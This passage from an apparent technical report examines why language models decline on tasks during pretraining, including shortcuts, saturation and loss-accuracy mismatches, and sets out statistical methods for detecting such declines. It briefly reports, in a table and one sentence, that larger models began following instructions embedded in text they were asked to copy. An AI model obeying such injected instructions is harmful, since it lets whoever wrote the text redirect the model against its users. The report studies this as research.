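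Fragility could also explain the difference between the two Olmo 3 checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, since the later one did worse after further training, but it is probably not the main explanation. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model had been trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter when its decline began, and Springer and colleagues found no decline in the 7-billion-parameter model at about 430. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had been trained on only about 140 tokens per parameter, and its two checkpoints differed widely in robustness even though they were close together in training.

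### A change in the training text

Like Olmo 3, the Japanese models finished with a stage of more specialised text, known as mid-training. After 10.5 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, they trained on about 1.26 trillion more, with half the text coming from a new collection of instructions and answers. Most scores held steady or improved during this stage, but scores fell on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). GSM8K is the strangest of the three because its score rose sharply when the new text was introduced and then declined.

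Liu and colleagues call the decline temporary because performance recovered in the next stage of training. They suggest that the model had temporarily specialised in the new text without losing its underlying mathematical ability. That may be right, but the next stage included more mathematics, so the model could equally have relearned something it had lost. Changes in the learning rate could also explain some of the decline. The learning rate fell to zero at the end of ordinary pretraining, which raised scores sharply, and then rose to half its peak for mid-training, which may have undone some of that gain. This explanation fits GSM8K badly, though, because that score rose while the learning rate was going up.

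A change of text can also make the training loss itself misleading. The model described by Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, has 8.9 billion parameters and learns to predict a summary of the next few tokens as well as the next token. They trained it on the same text as Olmo 3. In the first stage, loss and scores improved together. The average score rose from 39.6 to 49.0 per cent and fell between only one pair of the 14 checkpoints they tested. For the second stage, they compared three training recipes with the same amount of training:

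| Recipe | Final training loss | HumanEval (writing code) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HellaSwag (continuing a passage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Highest | 45.6% | 43.7% | 66.4% |
| V2 | Middle | 42.2% | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| V3 | Lowest | 40.0% | 37.2% | 67.3% |

The recipe with the lowest loss did worst on every benchmark except HellaSwag. The three recipes were separate runs, but the same thing could happen within one run whenever the text changes, because some text is easier to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on easy text and 3.0 on hard text. With the same weights, its training loss is 2.0 on an even mix and 1.4 if four-fifths of the text is easy.

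Cao and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the second-stage text and the text of the tasks. When they measured all three models on the same set of worked solutions, loss and scores no longer conflicted. V1 had the lowest loss on code (0.733, against 0.750 and 0.760), mathematics, science and logic. So V1 had learned the relevant material best, although the training loss did not reflect this.

Measuring loss on a fixed sample of text avoids this problem. If new text caused a decline in scores, the decline should begin around the time the text mix changed, and training on the old mix for a while should undo it. These checks don't completely rule out a shortcut, because the new text may be what makes a misleading cue more useful. Testing for a shortcut still requires conflict and agreement items.

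### Small models that run out of room

Van der Wal and colleagues attributed the falling scores of small Pythia models to a limitation described in *Why Do Small Language Models Underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024). The smallest of the main Pythia models computes the logits of about 50,000 tokens from a vector of only 512 numbers. If the logits for every possible context were written out as a table, with one row per context, every row would be a weighted sum of the same 512 rows. The token probabilities in real text don't fit this restriction, so the model can only approximate them.

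Godey and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 1,000 numbers in this vector tend to develop degenerate internal vectors late in training, and then perform worse. They call this saturation. It disappears in larger models, so it is the opposite of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones.

Saturation can come with rising loss, whereas the claim about shortcuts requires loss to fall. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, Godey and colleagues found that loss on a sample of the training text rises late in the run. The small Pythia models that lost the pronoun rule are in this size range, so their loss may not have been falling during some of their decline. Running the pronoun test and measuring loss on a fixed sample at the same checkpoints would be an easy way to settle this. Li and Sreedhar's own web-trained models are harder to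 explain this way because their loss curves looked normal, though models that small must also have short vectors.

Saturation should also hurt many unrelated tasks at about the same time, whereas one shortcut should hurt only the tasks on which it gives wrong answers. If a shortcut is responsible, making its cue less useful in the training text should prevent the decline, but if the vectors have too few dimensions, only a wider model or a different output layer should prevent it.

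### Better at pretraining, worse at the tasks

The clearest recent example of loss and accuracy moving in opposite directions comes from brain recordings. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained models on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A separate program converted short pieces of the recordings into codes, and the models learned to predict the codes of hidden pieces. The researchers then tested the models on 23 classification tasks, such as identifying emotions or sleep stages.

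Between epochs 29 and 49 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the pretraining loss of one model with 46 million parameters fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05 to 57.07 per cent. The average accuracy of a model of the same size trained on a larger dataset also fell by about two points, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks.

These declines are less certain than they look. The researchers chose the checkpoint at epoch 29 because it had the highest score, so some of the later drop is expected by chance. If each task's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 16 of the 23 would fall about 5 per cent of the time, and more often when the earlier checkpoint was chosen for being the best. The models also trained on the same recordings up to 50 times, so part of the fall in loss may come from memorising them.

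Fragility probably contributed too, since the learning rate was falling throughout. The researchers also tested the models without changing their weights, by training only a simple classifier on their output. On that test, the same two checkpoints of the 46-million-parameter model scored 54.09 and 53.53 per cent, about half a point apart instead of two. But fragility can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller model's score on this test fell from 52.98 to 51.71 per cent between epochs 9 and 49, without any fine-tuning of its weights, while its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949.

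A plausible explanation is that the models spent the later epochs learning details of the signal that help to fill in hidden pieces but don't help with the 23 tasks, and that this displaced something more useful. That would be a mismatch between the pretraining objective and the tasks, but it need not involve a shortcut, because learning something irrelevant is different from relying on a cue that gives wrong answers. A shortcut is also possible, since the characteristic noise of each hospital's equipment might help a model to predict hidden pieces and then mislead a classifier on several tasks. To test this, someone would have to find recordings where the noise points to the wrong class and check whether the later checkpoint fails on those in particular. *LaBraM at Scale* does not include such a test, so it isn't evidence for harmful shortcuts.

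### When loss rises and accuracy doesn't fall

Loss can also rise without accuracy falling. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models for many passes over small amounts of text. Some were ordinary next-token predictors, and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens in any order. In some runs, validation loss eventually rose, which most researchers would take as a sign of overfitting, but benchmark accuracy did not necessarily get worse.

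Loss depends on the absolute probabilities of answers, while multiple-choice accuracy depends on their relative probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a log-probability of −4.0 and the best wrong answer has −3.5. After more training, the right answer falls to −5.0 and the wrong one to −6.0. The loss on the right answer has risen from 4.0 to 5.0 nats, but its margin over the wrong answer has gone from −0.5 to +1.0, so the model now gets the question right.

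Overconfidence can raise the average loss without affecting many answers. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 in nine cases out of ten and 0.2 in the tenth. With more training on the same text, these become 0.9 and 0.001. The model has improved on 90 per cent of tokens, but its average loss has risen from 0.62 to 0.79, because the one very confident mistake adds more loss than the nine modest improvements remove.

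Ni and colleagues trained models on low-, medium- and high-quality web text. Better text gave higher benchmark scores, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They also attribute this mismatch to overconfidence. That may be part of the reason, but they measured validation loss on a different web collection, which the medium-quality text may have resembled most closely.

A model can also have lower loss on text from a task and still be less accurate on the task. After its second stage, the 8.9-billion-parameter model of Cao and colleagues had a training loss 0.027 lower than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the same text. It also gave a higher probability to the reference solutions of the HumanEval programming problems (0.339 bits per byte against 0.362, where lower is better). But it solved 45.6 per cent of those problems, while Olmo 3 solved 49.3 per cent. A model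 has to write a working program to solve a problem, and giving the reference solution more probability doesn't help if faulty programs gain even more probability.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same decline, so the others are worth checking even when there is evidence for one.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
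| Fluctuation | Answers change in both directions, and the decline shrinks or disappears when neighbouring checkpoints are averaged |
| Fragility under fine-tuning | The base model's own score doesn't fall, and equal noise in the weights does more damage to the later checkpoint |
| New training text | The decline starts when the text changes, and training on the old mix reverses it |
| Saturation in a small model | Loss on a fixed sample stops falling or rises, unrelated tasks decline together, and wider models escape |
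| Objective and task don't match | Scores fall on agreement items as well as conflict items, with no common pattern in the errors |
| Overconfidence | Loss rises, but the margin between right and wrong answers holds up or grows |
| Shortcut | The margin falls on conflict items but not on agreement items, and weakening the cue restores it |

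## Detecting a shortcut with task measurements

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can watch for it during training. Li and Sreedhar's study of the pronoun rule comes closest to demonstrating how, and recent work on the statistics of evaluation supplies most of what that study lacks.

### Writing the items

The first step is to name the rule and the cue most likely to compete with it, precisely enough to predict the wrong answers. For example, "The model may answer *he* after girls' names because *he* is more common" predicts which items the model will fail and which it will still get right, while "The model may get worse at pronouns" is too vague to do so.

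The next step is to write a few hundred conflict items and as many matching agreement items. Both are needed because a model can score perfectly on conflict items without knowing the rule. Li and Sreedhar built a baseline that predicts the next token from up to four preceding tokens, using counts from the training text. On the stories, it got every conflict item right but only a third of the agreement items. Running a baseline like this on new items takes little effort and can expose this problem before training starts.

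The items should come in two sets that share no names or sentence patterns, one for monitoring and one for checking any decline. The lowest score in a long series is partly low by chance, so it tends to exaggerate the decline. To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin chose the worst checkpoint using one set of names and measured accuracy there with another. Accuracy was lowest at the same checkpoint for both sets.

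At every checkpoint, the developer should record the log-probability margin as well as accuracy, because the margin can give an earlier warning. Suppose the average margin on 500 items falls from 4 to 3 nats, with a standard deviation of 1 nat between items. Accuracy stays above 99.8 per cent, but the fall is about 16 times its standard error. A falling margin alone isn't enough to raise an alarm, though, because in the models trained on stories it fell by at least 9 nats and the rule survived.

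### How large a drop has to be

If a model gets about half of 500 independent items right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.2 points, so a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would need a drop of about 5.2 points.

Two checkpoints that answer the same items allow a more sensitive test, because only the items whose results changed matter. Suppose that 10 per cent of the items go from right to wrong and 5 per cent go from wrong to right. The score drops by 5 points, and the standard error of the paired difference is

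√((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 500) ≈ 0.017

The drop is now 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, which is 2.2 points here. It should often be smaller for neighbouring checkpoints, since they tend to agree on more items.

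Averaging over checkpoints can also make a difference between runs easier to detect. Wang used 500 programming problems to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The paired difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, but it rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results on each problem over five consecutive checkpoints.

A smooth curve can still be misleading, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. If those questions are unrepresentative, the same error affects the whole curve, and averaging won't reveal it.

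Items that share a sentence pattern cause a further problem, because a model tends to get them right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. As a rough guide, the ordinary standard error needs to be multiplied by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items per pattern and ρ is the correlation between items with the same pattern. With 25 patterns of 20 items each and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 5.8 points, and the 500 items are worth only about 75 independent ones. The correction can be even larger. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing evaluation results, cites cases where it more than triples the standard error.

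Resampling can also account for clusters, but only if it resamples the clusters themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Dahiya and Blondin resample sentence patterns first, then items within them. Li and Sreedhar resample items within each pattern but keep the patterns fixed, so their intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new sentence patterns.

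Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms. A developer who tests 100 tasks at 100 checkpoints makes 10,000 comparisons, and at the 5 per cent level about 500 will be false alarms even if the model never gets worse at any task. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by 10,000. With the unpaired standard error of 3.2 points, only a drop of about 14 points would then count, which is enough to catch the collapse of the pronoun rule but not a mild decline. Testing five rules carefully chosen in advance, instead of 100 tasks, reduces the expected number of false alarms to 25 before any correction.

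### How closely to space the checkpoints

If a dip is shorter than the gap between checkpoints, the chance of seeing it is the length of the dip divided by the gap. For a dip that lasts 20 billion tokens:

| Gap between checkpoints | Example | Checkpoints inside the dip | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion tokens | Pythia, after step 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 100% |
| 4 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 100% |
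| 20 billion | The Olmo 3 subtraction results | 1 | 100% |
| 210 billion | Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 0 or 1 | 10% |

A single low checkpoint is weak evidence, but averaging neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise can hide a short dip. On the Olmo 3 subtraction test, averaging the score of zero with its two neighbours gives 54 per cent, which looks like a mild decline. To get three checkpoints inside a dip of 20 billion tokens, checkpoints can be at most about 6.7 billion tokens apart, which requires roughly 825 of them over a run of 5.5 trillion tokens.

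Saving that many copies of a large model would take a lot of storage, but the developer doesn't need to keep them, because the training program can pause, score the items and continue. A test of 1,000 prompts with 100 tokens each involves 100,000 tokens, which takes negligible computation compared with the 6.7 billion tokens of training between tests. Outside researchers can't do this, so they can see only the dips that are present in the released checkpoints.

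### Setting the alarm in advance

The developer should set the thresholds for an alarm before seeing any scores, because almost any curve can look like a decline under some threshold. Li and Sreedhar set their thresholds in advance and recorded them in a public log of changes to their code. They smoothed the scores over three checkpoints and counted a rule as learned if the model's smoothed accuracy on conflict items reached 80 per cent, and as lost if that accuracy ended at 60 per cent or below. The result counted only if accuracy on agreement items ended at 80 per cent or more and had fallen by less than 15 points from its peak.

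Fixed thresholds are better than comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far, because the best score is usually partly luck. But they work well only when the test has enough items. A model whose true accuracy is 80 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of scoring 60 per cent or less on a twelve-item test, even if the items are independent. On a 500-item test, a score of 60 per cent would be about 11 standard errors below the model's true accuracy.

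Li and Sreedhar did not classify a run as "lost" if its score was still changing near the end. That criterion is sensible for describing a finished model, but monitoring would need a different one, because an alarm should go off while the score is falling.

The developer also needs to know how much scores normally vary. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying either the random starting weights or the order of the data. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order), so a developer can roughly tell which benchmarks are noisy from one run, without training more models. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model covered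 a range of 1.7 points.

However, this method would treat real swings as noise. On the Olmo 3 subtraction test, the variation between checkpoints is so large that no drop would stand out. A better measure of noise is the variation on an ordinary version of the same task, such as film reviews with the correct labels instead of swapped ones.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts an earlier method for measuring output quality. That earlier method included two further checks that would be useful for testing an alarm. The first compared two samples from the same model, where any difference must be an error. The second ran the test on cases with a known effect. The early dip in the Pythia models would be a convenient case, because the checkpoints are public and an alarm that misses the dip is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

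### Confirming a decline

The easiest way to check an alarm is to score the second set of items at the same checkpoints. If scores on that set don't decline, the original decline was probably due to chance or something peculiar to the original wording.

A second training run shows whether the decline depends on the random starting weights or the order of the data. Li and Sreedhar ran everything three times, which was practical because each run took about half an hour on a single graphics processor. Repeating the pretraining of a large model for this is impractical, but a developer could restart from a checkpoint just before the decline and continue with the data in a different order. That would at least test whether the decline depends on the particular text in that stretch.

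Neither check identifies the cause. Finding it takes an intervention inside the model, which can be fairly simple. Before looking for individual attention heads, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the 160-million-parameter Pythia model's internal vectors at the second mention of the repeated name with random ones of the same length. This raised the average margin from −0.75 to +0.17 nats at the low point, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.34 at the end of training. The information at that position was therefore harming the model's answers at the low point and helping them by the end, although the experiment doesn't show what the information was. If a shortcut took over late, disrupting its cue should help more at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one.

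### What each measurement misses

Conflict items are the best available measurement for detecting a shortcut, but they take the most preparation. The other measurements are worth recording if one keeps in mind what they can miss.

| Measurement | Useful for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Checking that training works at all | Failures on rare kinds of token |
| Bits per byte on right answers | Smooth comparison of models | A wrong answer that gains more probability than the right one |
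| Benchmark accuracy | Noticing broad declines | The cause, and any change that doesn't alter which answer ranks first |
| Conflict and agreement items | Testing for a named shortcut | Shortcuts that nobody has thought of |
| Counts of evidence in the training text | Choosing which rules to watch | When a decline happens, and whether it happens at all |
| Measures of activations and gradients | Possibly finding checkpoints to examine | Which task is affected, and often the decline itself |

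If the model trains on the same text many times, even the first row also needs the loss on held-out text. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens. With large batches, the model eventually reached a lower training loss than with smaller batches, but its held-out loss stayed higher and later rose.

Bits per byte is attractive because it is much less noisy than accuracy. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the noise between checkpoints. Changing from the usual score to bits per byte raised this ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. On 90 per cent of the benchmarks, it also made small models' scores better predictors of how larger models would rank. That is a strong argument for using it to choose between training corpora. But bits per byte ignores wrong answers, so a developer who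 adopts it gives up the comparison between right and wrong answers that would reveal a shortcut. The margin includes both and is just as easy to compute.

Counts of how often the training text supports a rule depend heavily on the counting method. For the pronoun rule in web text, Li and Sreedhar's three counts give 0.46, 1.7 and 6.94 supporting cases for every competing one. We would expect the rule to lose if the ratio were 0.46 and to win easily if it were 6.94. The ratio also stays roughly the same throughout a run on shuffled text, so it can't explain why a rule collapses at step 2,800 and not at step 1,000.

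### Predicting the decline from inside the model

A general internal measure would be useful because it might detect a shortcut that no one had specified in advance. One common idea is that simpler solutions generalise better, so a complexity measure might identify the checkpoints that will do well on conflict items.

Wen and colleagues tested seven such measures on Olmo 3. One, RankMe, estimates how many directions a set of internal vectors spreads across. It gives 4 if four directions matter equally, but about 1.2 if one of the four accounts for 97 per cent of the variation. Others measured gradient size, how similar the gradients were for different examples, and how far a single direction dominated them. The researchers correlated each measure with the probability of the right answer across checkpoints, chose the layer with the strongest correlation, and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

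In the blog post, Wen and colleagues reported average correlations of 0.45 to 0.54, and the range in the later paper is 0.35 to 0.56. A random measure reached 0.40, which makes these correlations less impressive. It scored that high because the layer with the highest correlation was chosen. With 30 checkpoints, for instance, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the highest of 40 independent correlations averages about 0.40.

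Some correlations on individual datasets were much stronger, but their signs were inconsistent. On one dataset, RankMe's correlation with the right answer was +0.65 at one layer and −0.67 at another. So a developer would need scores on conflict items to know which layer to use and whether a high value was good or bad, and those scores would already show the decline.

Similar measures have failed on a different kind of data. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in masked parts of molecules written as text, then used them to predict chemical properties. Pretraining loss kept falling, but when they trained only a simple predictor on the models' internal vectors, lower loss tended to go with worse performance on 26 of 36 tasks. Neither the curvature of the loss nor how much the pretraining and task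 gradients differed reliably predicted performance. The study didn't use next-token prediction or look for shortcuts, so it supports the negative result only indirectly.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

The main limit of conflict items is that someone has to suspect the shortcut before writing them. Researchers can look for candidate shortcuts in the losses on individual tokens, because a model that starts to rely on a misleading cue should get worse at a recognisable group of tokens.

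In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a search of this kind to find skills that models suddenly gain. They recorded the loss on each example throughout training and grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times. Because one example may depend on several skills, their method, POLCA, also divides each change in loss into parts that come from weight changes in different directions. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, and POLCA also identified the examples that required carrying a digit.

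To find lost skills, one would look for groups whose loss fell and later rose. The method would need some adjustment, because Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss rises over the run. A shortcut that lowers average loss should pass that filter, but other causes of lost skills might not.

The harder problem is the number of tokens to search. If Li and Sreedhar's count of word pairs covers the whole run, cases that support the pronoun rule occur about 16 times per million tokens. In the training run that *Rho-1* tracked, loss rose on 12 per cent of tokens, or 120,000 per million. At these rates, finding 500 relevant cases would take a sample of about 30 million tokens, and those cases would be mixed in with several million other tokens whose loss had also risen.

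Recording which token the model now prefers whenever the loss rises would help distinguish a shortcut from scattered forgetting. Forgetting should produce varied wrong answers, while a shortcut should produce the same one repeatedly, such as *he* in place of *she*. Comparing two training runs would remove more of the noise, because sudden rises that come from the text tend to appear in both. The search would still only suggest a shortcut, so the developer would have to test it on newly written conflict items, not on the tokens used to find it.

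### After an alarm

Before changing anything, the developer should check whether the decline affects the tasks people will use the model for. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* found that higher scores on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences did not consistently come with better performance on other tasks. A decline on an equally narrow test may likewise come with little decline elsewhere.

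Waiting for task performance to recover is reasonable if the decline comes early and the shortcut also gives poor predictions in the contexts where it fails the task. The Pythia models recovered from their preference for the repeated name without intervention. The web-trained pronoun models did not recover before training ended, so the wait should have a limit.

If the decline lasts, the developer can easily go back to an earlier saved checkpoint, but this loses everything the model has learned since. The main evidence that it can be worthwhile is that the Olmo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens did better after further training than the one at 4.9 trillion. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints loses less of that learning, but on the subtraction test it only made the swings smaller.

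Changing the training text is more promising, though results are mixed. In one small experiment, with one checkpoint and one test, training on text chosen for its association with better scores kept Olmo 3 answering correctly. Adding sentences that supported the pronoun rule, even in large amounts, did not restore it. Weakening the competing cue may work better. Replacing masculine pronouns late in training substantially changed which pronouns the Pythia models chose, but that edit was far too crude to serve as a repair. Nobody has tried a more selective version on a rule that a model has lost.

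A developer could also edit the model by copying the weights of a few attention heads from a good checkpoint into a bad one. Copying a single head partly repaired the early dip on the name task, but those weights came from the end of training and went into a much earlier model. To repair a late decline, the developer would have to copy weights from an earlier checkpoint into a later one, and they might no longer work there because the rest of the model has continued to change. The edit could also harm other tasks that use the same heads, so the developer would need to rerun the full set of ordinary benchmarks before keeping it.

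## How common the problem is in language-model pretraining

Whether this kind of monitoring is worth the effort depends on how often models get worse at a task during pretraining. The published studies lack the random sample of tasks people use models for that a fair estimate would need. The best-known studies start from tasks that researchers picked because larger models fail at them, which makes declines look common.

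### Tasks picked because larger models fail

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and 11 won prizes. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model is told to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder".

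Michaelov and Bergen looked for the same kind of failure within single training runs in *Emergent Inabilities?* (2023). They tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. They used ten of the prizewinning tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar test on eight unreleased Anthropic models with 1.6 million to 52 billion parameters, at 15 checkpoints over 400 billion tokens.

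| Task | What misleads the model | Pythia scores during training | Anthropic scores during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Example bets that paid off whenever they were wise | Fell | Fell at all sizes |
| Pattern Match Suppression | A repeating sequence that should end unexpectedly | Fell | Fell at all sizes |
| NeQA | An ordinary question with "not" added | No clear trend | Fell at all sizes |
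| Sig Figs | Rounding to decimal places, not significant figures | No clear trend | Fell in larger models |
| Into the Unknown | Information already in the prompt | No clear trend | Fell in larger models |
| Memo Trap | A famous quotation | Fell | Rose, then fell in larger models |
| Redefine | The usual meaning of a symbol | Fell in the two largest | Rose, then fell in larger models |
| Repetitive Algebra | The answer to the last example | Fell in the largest | Rose, then fell in larger models |
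| Prompt Injection | An instruction inside text to be copied | Not tested | Rose, then fell in larger models |
| Resisting Correction | The correct form of a misspelt word | Fell in the largest | Mostly fell, then rose; fell again in the largest |
| Modus Tollens | A common logical mistake | No clear trend | Reversed several times |
| TruthfulQA (two versions) | Common misconceptions | Fell | Not tested |

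Pythia's scores clearly declined on five of the 12 tasks (42 per cent), and on three more they declined only in the largest models. The Anthropic models' scores on nine of the 11 prizewinning tasks (82 per cent) either fell or rose and then fell, at least in the larger models. These percentages can't be applied to tasks in general because of how the tasks were chosen. But the results do show that the declines aren't just a limitation of small models, because Pythia's scores on the five tasks fell faster in larger models, whereas saturation affects only small ones.

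The Pythia count is less reliable than it looks, because the two TruthfulQA versions use the same questions and the statistical test treats 64 scores as independent although they come from only eight training runs. Only two of the eight checkpoints are from the second half of training, so the study provides little evidence about whether the declines came late. At least one decline in the Anthropic models came very early. In all but the smallest model, scores on Pattern Match Suppression dropped sharply after about 1 billion tokens, or 0.25% of training.

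The models also probably had not learned the intended rule before they got worse. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks. In Memo Trap, the right word is already in the prompt, and a model that repeats recent words would choose it. In Repetitive Algebra, nine worked examples have the same answer as the question, and the last example has a different one. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that smaller models may copy the most common answer, which is right, while larger ones copy the most recent, which is wrong. If the same change happens during training, the model has only replaced one shortcut with another.

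Neither study used matched agreement items or altered the models to find the cause, so the causal condition remains untested. A shortcut is still the most likely explanation, because each task is designed so that a particular cue leads to the wrong answer. Some of the declines may also reflect better prediction of web text. Pythia was not trained to follow instructions, and web text that contains "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with *fonder*.

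### Scores that recover in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the prizewinning tasks. The largest model has 540 billion parameters and took about four and a half times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. Scores kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four falling trends U-shaped or flat.

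Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that each prompt contains an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. On NeQA, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one answers the question as if "not" were missing, and a large enough one should take the "not" into account. Performance would then decline only over a middle range of model sizes. However, the recovery was often incomplete, and larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction. On Prompt Injection, several model families showed the opposite pattern. As they grew, they got better at copying the text, then began to follow the instructions inside it.

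McKenzie and colleagues also report that GPT-4, released in 2023, got every Hindsight Neglect question right and was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but did worse on Memo Trap than all the GPT-3 models. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they usually reason in writing before answering, which should help. When Wei and colleagues added an example with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, PaLM models of every size got almost all the Modus Tollens questions right.

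These comparisons are all between finished models of different sizes, so they don't show that one model would recover if its developers trained it for longer. The Pythia and Anthropic runs probably ended too early to show whether it would. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, the largest Pythia model used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the largest PaLM model, and the largest Anthropic model used about 5 per cent. The larger Olmo 3 and Apertus models used roughly 0.4 and 2.5 times as much as PaLM. Their scores on similar prompts still swung up and down, so reaching PaLM's scale does not guarantee a stable recovery.

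### Tasks chosen for other reasons

BLiMP is a better basis for estimating how common the problem is, because its 67 tests were not chosen for having declining scores. The tests cover 12 areas of English grammar, and in each one a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different, ungrammatical one.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, plotted the scores of six Pythia models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and sorted the 402 curves by shape. They classed 90 of the curves (22 per cent) as ill-behaved, though the share was 15 to 20 per cent for the larger models. They also trained four models themselves, with 11 million parameters or fewer, and classed 73 of those models' 268 curves (27 per cent) as ill-behaved.

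Fewer than 22 per cent of the Pythia curves ended in a clear decline, because the ill-behaved curves include those that never settle down as well as those that peak and then fall. Bunzeck and Zarrieß count another 16 curves (4 per cent) that dipped and recovered as well-behaved. They sorted the curves largely by eye and did not test whether a shortcut was responsible.

A lack of suitable examples in the training text may explain some of the poor scores. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text and found that it scored below chance on nine of the 67 tests. Scoring below chance means favoring the ungrammatical sentences, which is more likely to result from a misleading cue than from simply not having learned the rule. On one of the nine tests, which uses sentences like "It's herself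 that Karen blamed", accuracy rose early in a longer training run and later fell.

They then replaced 1 per cent of the training text with documents that contained about 3,000 sentences of the relevant type. Scores improved on eight of the nine tests. On the *herself* test, accuracy rose from 37.2 to 78.9 per cent, and even 30 example sentences raised it to 72.3. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 49.6 per cent after training on more than 15 trillion tokens. These results are much more encouraging than the failed attempts to preserve the pronoun rule. But the improved models trained on only 100 million tokens, repeated 20 times, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra sentences would have prevented the decline in the longer run.

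A test's overall score can also hide a decline on its conflict items. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, examined subject-verb agreement in the PolyPythias models. In "The athlete near the bikes is", the verb should agree with *athlete*, but the nearest noun, *bikes*, is plural. The models first preferred *is* in nearly all sentences because it is more common than *are*. They then started to follow the nearest noun, which raised their accuracy on most sentences with plural subjects but lowered it on sentences like this one, a drop that barely showed in the average.

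The drop came between about steps 128 and 512, within the first 0.4 per cent of training, and accuracy later recovered. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) describes similar dips in many areas of Chinese grammar. The dips began a little after 100 million tokens in runs of 3 billion, and scores then rose again. Temporary declines on grammar tests therefore seem fairly common early in training, but they are not the late failures this report examines.

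### Evidence of stability

Models' overall behaviour changes in a very regular way during pretraining. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints from models with three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how far each model's predictions depended on how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close it is in meaning to the context. In every model, the influence of word frequency rose and then fall while that of the previous four words grew, and then the changes slowed. Models did not generally return to simpler cues later in training.

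The models never stopped overrating common words, though, and smaller models did so more than larger ones. This is consistent with the smallest Pythia models losing the pronoun rule and those with 410 million parameters or more keeping it. A pattern averaged over tens of thousands of ordinary words also can't rule out the loss of a rule that rarely matters.

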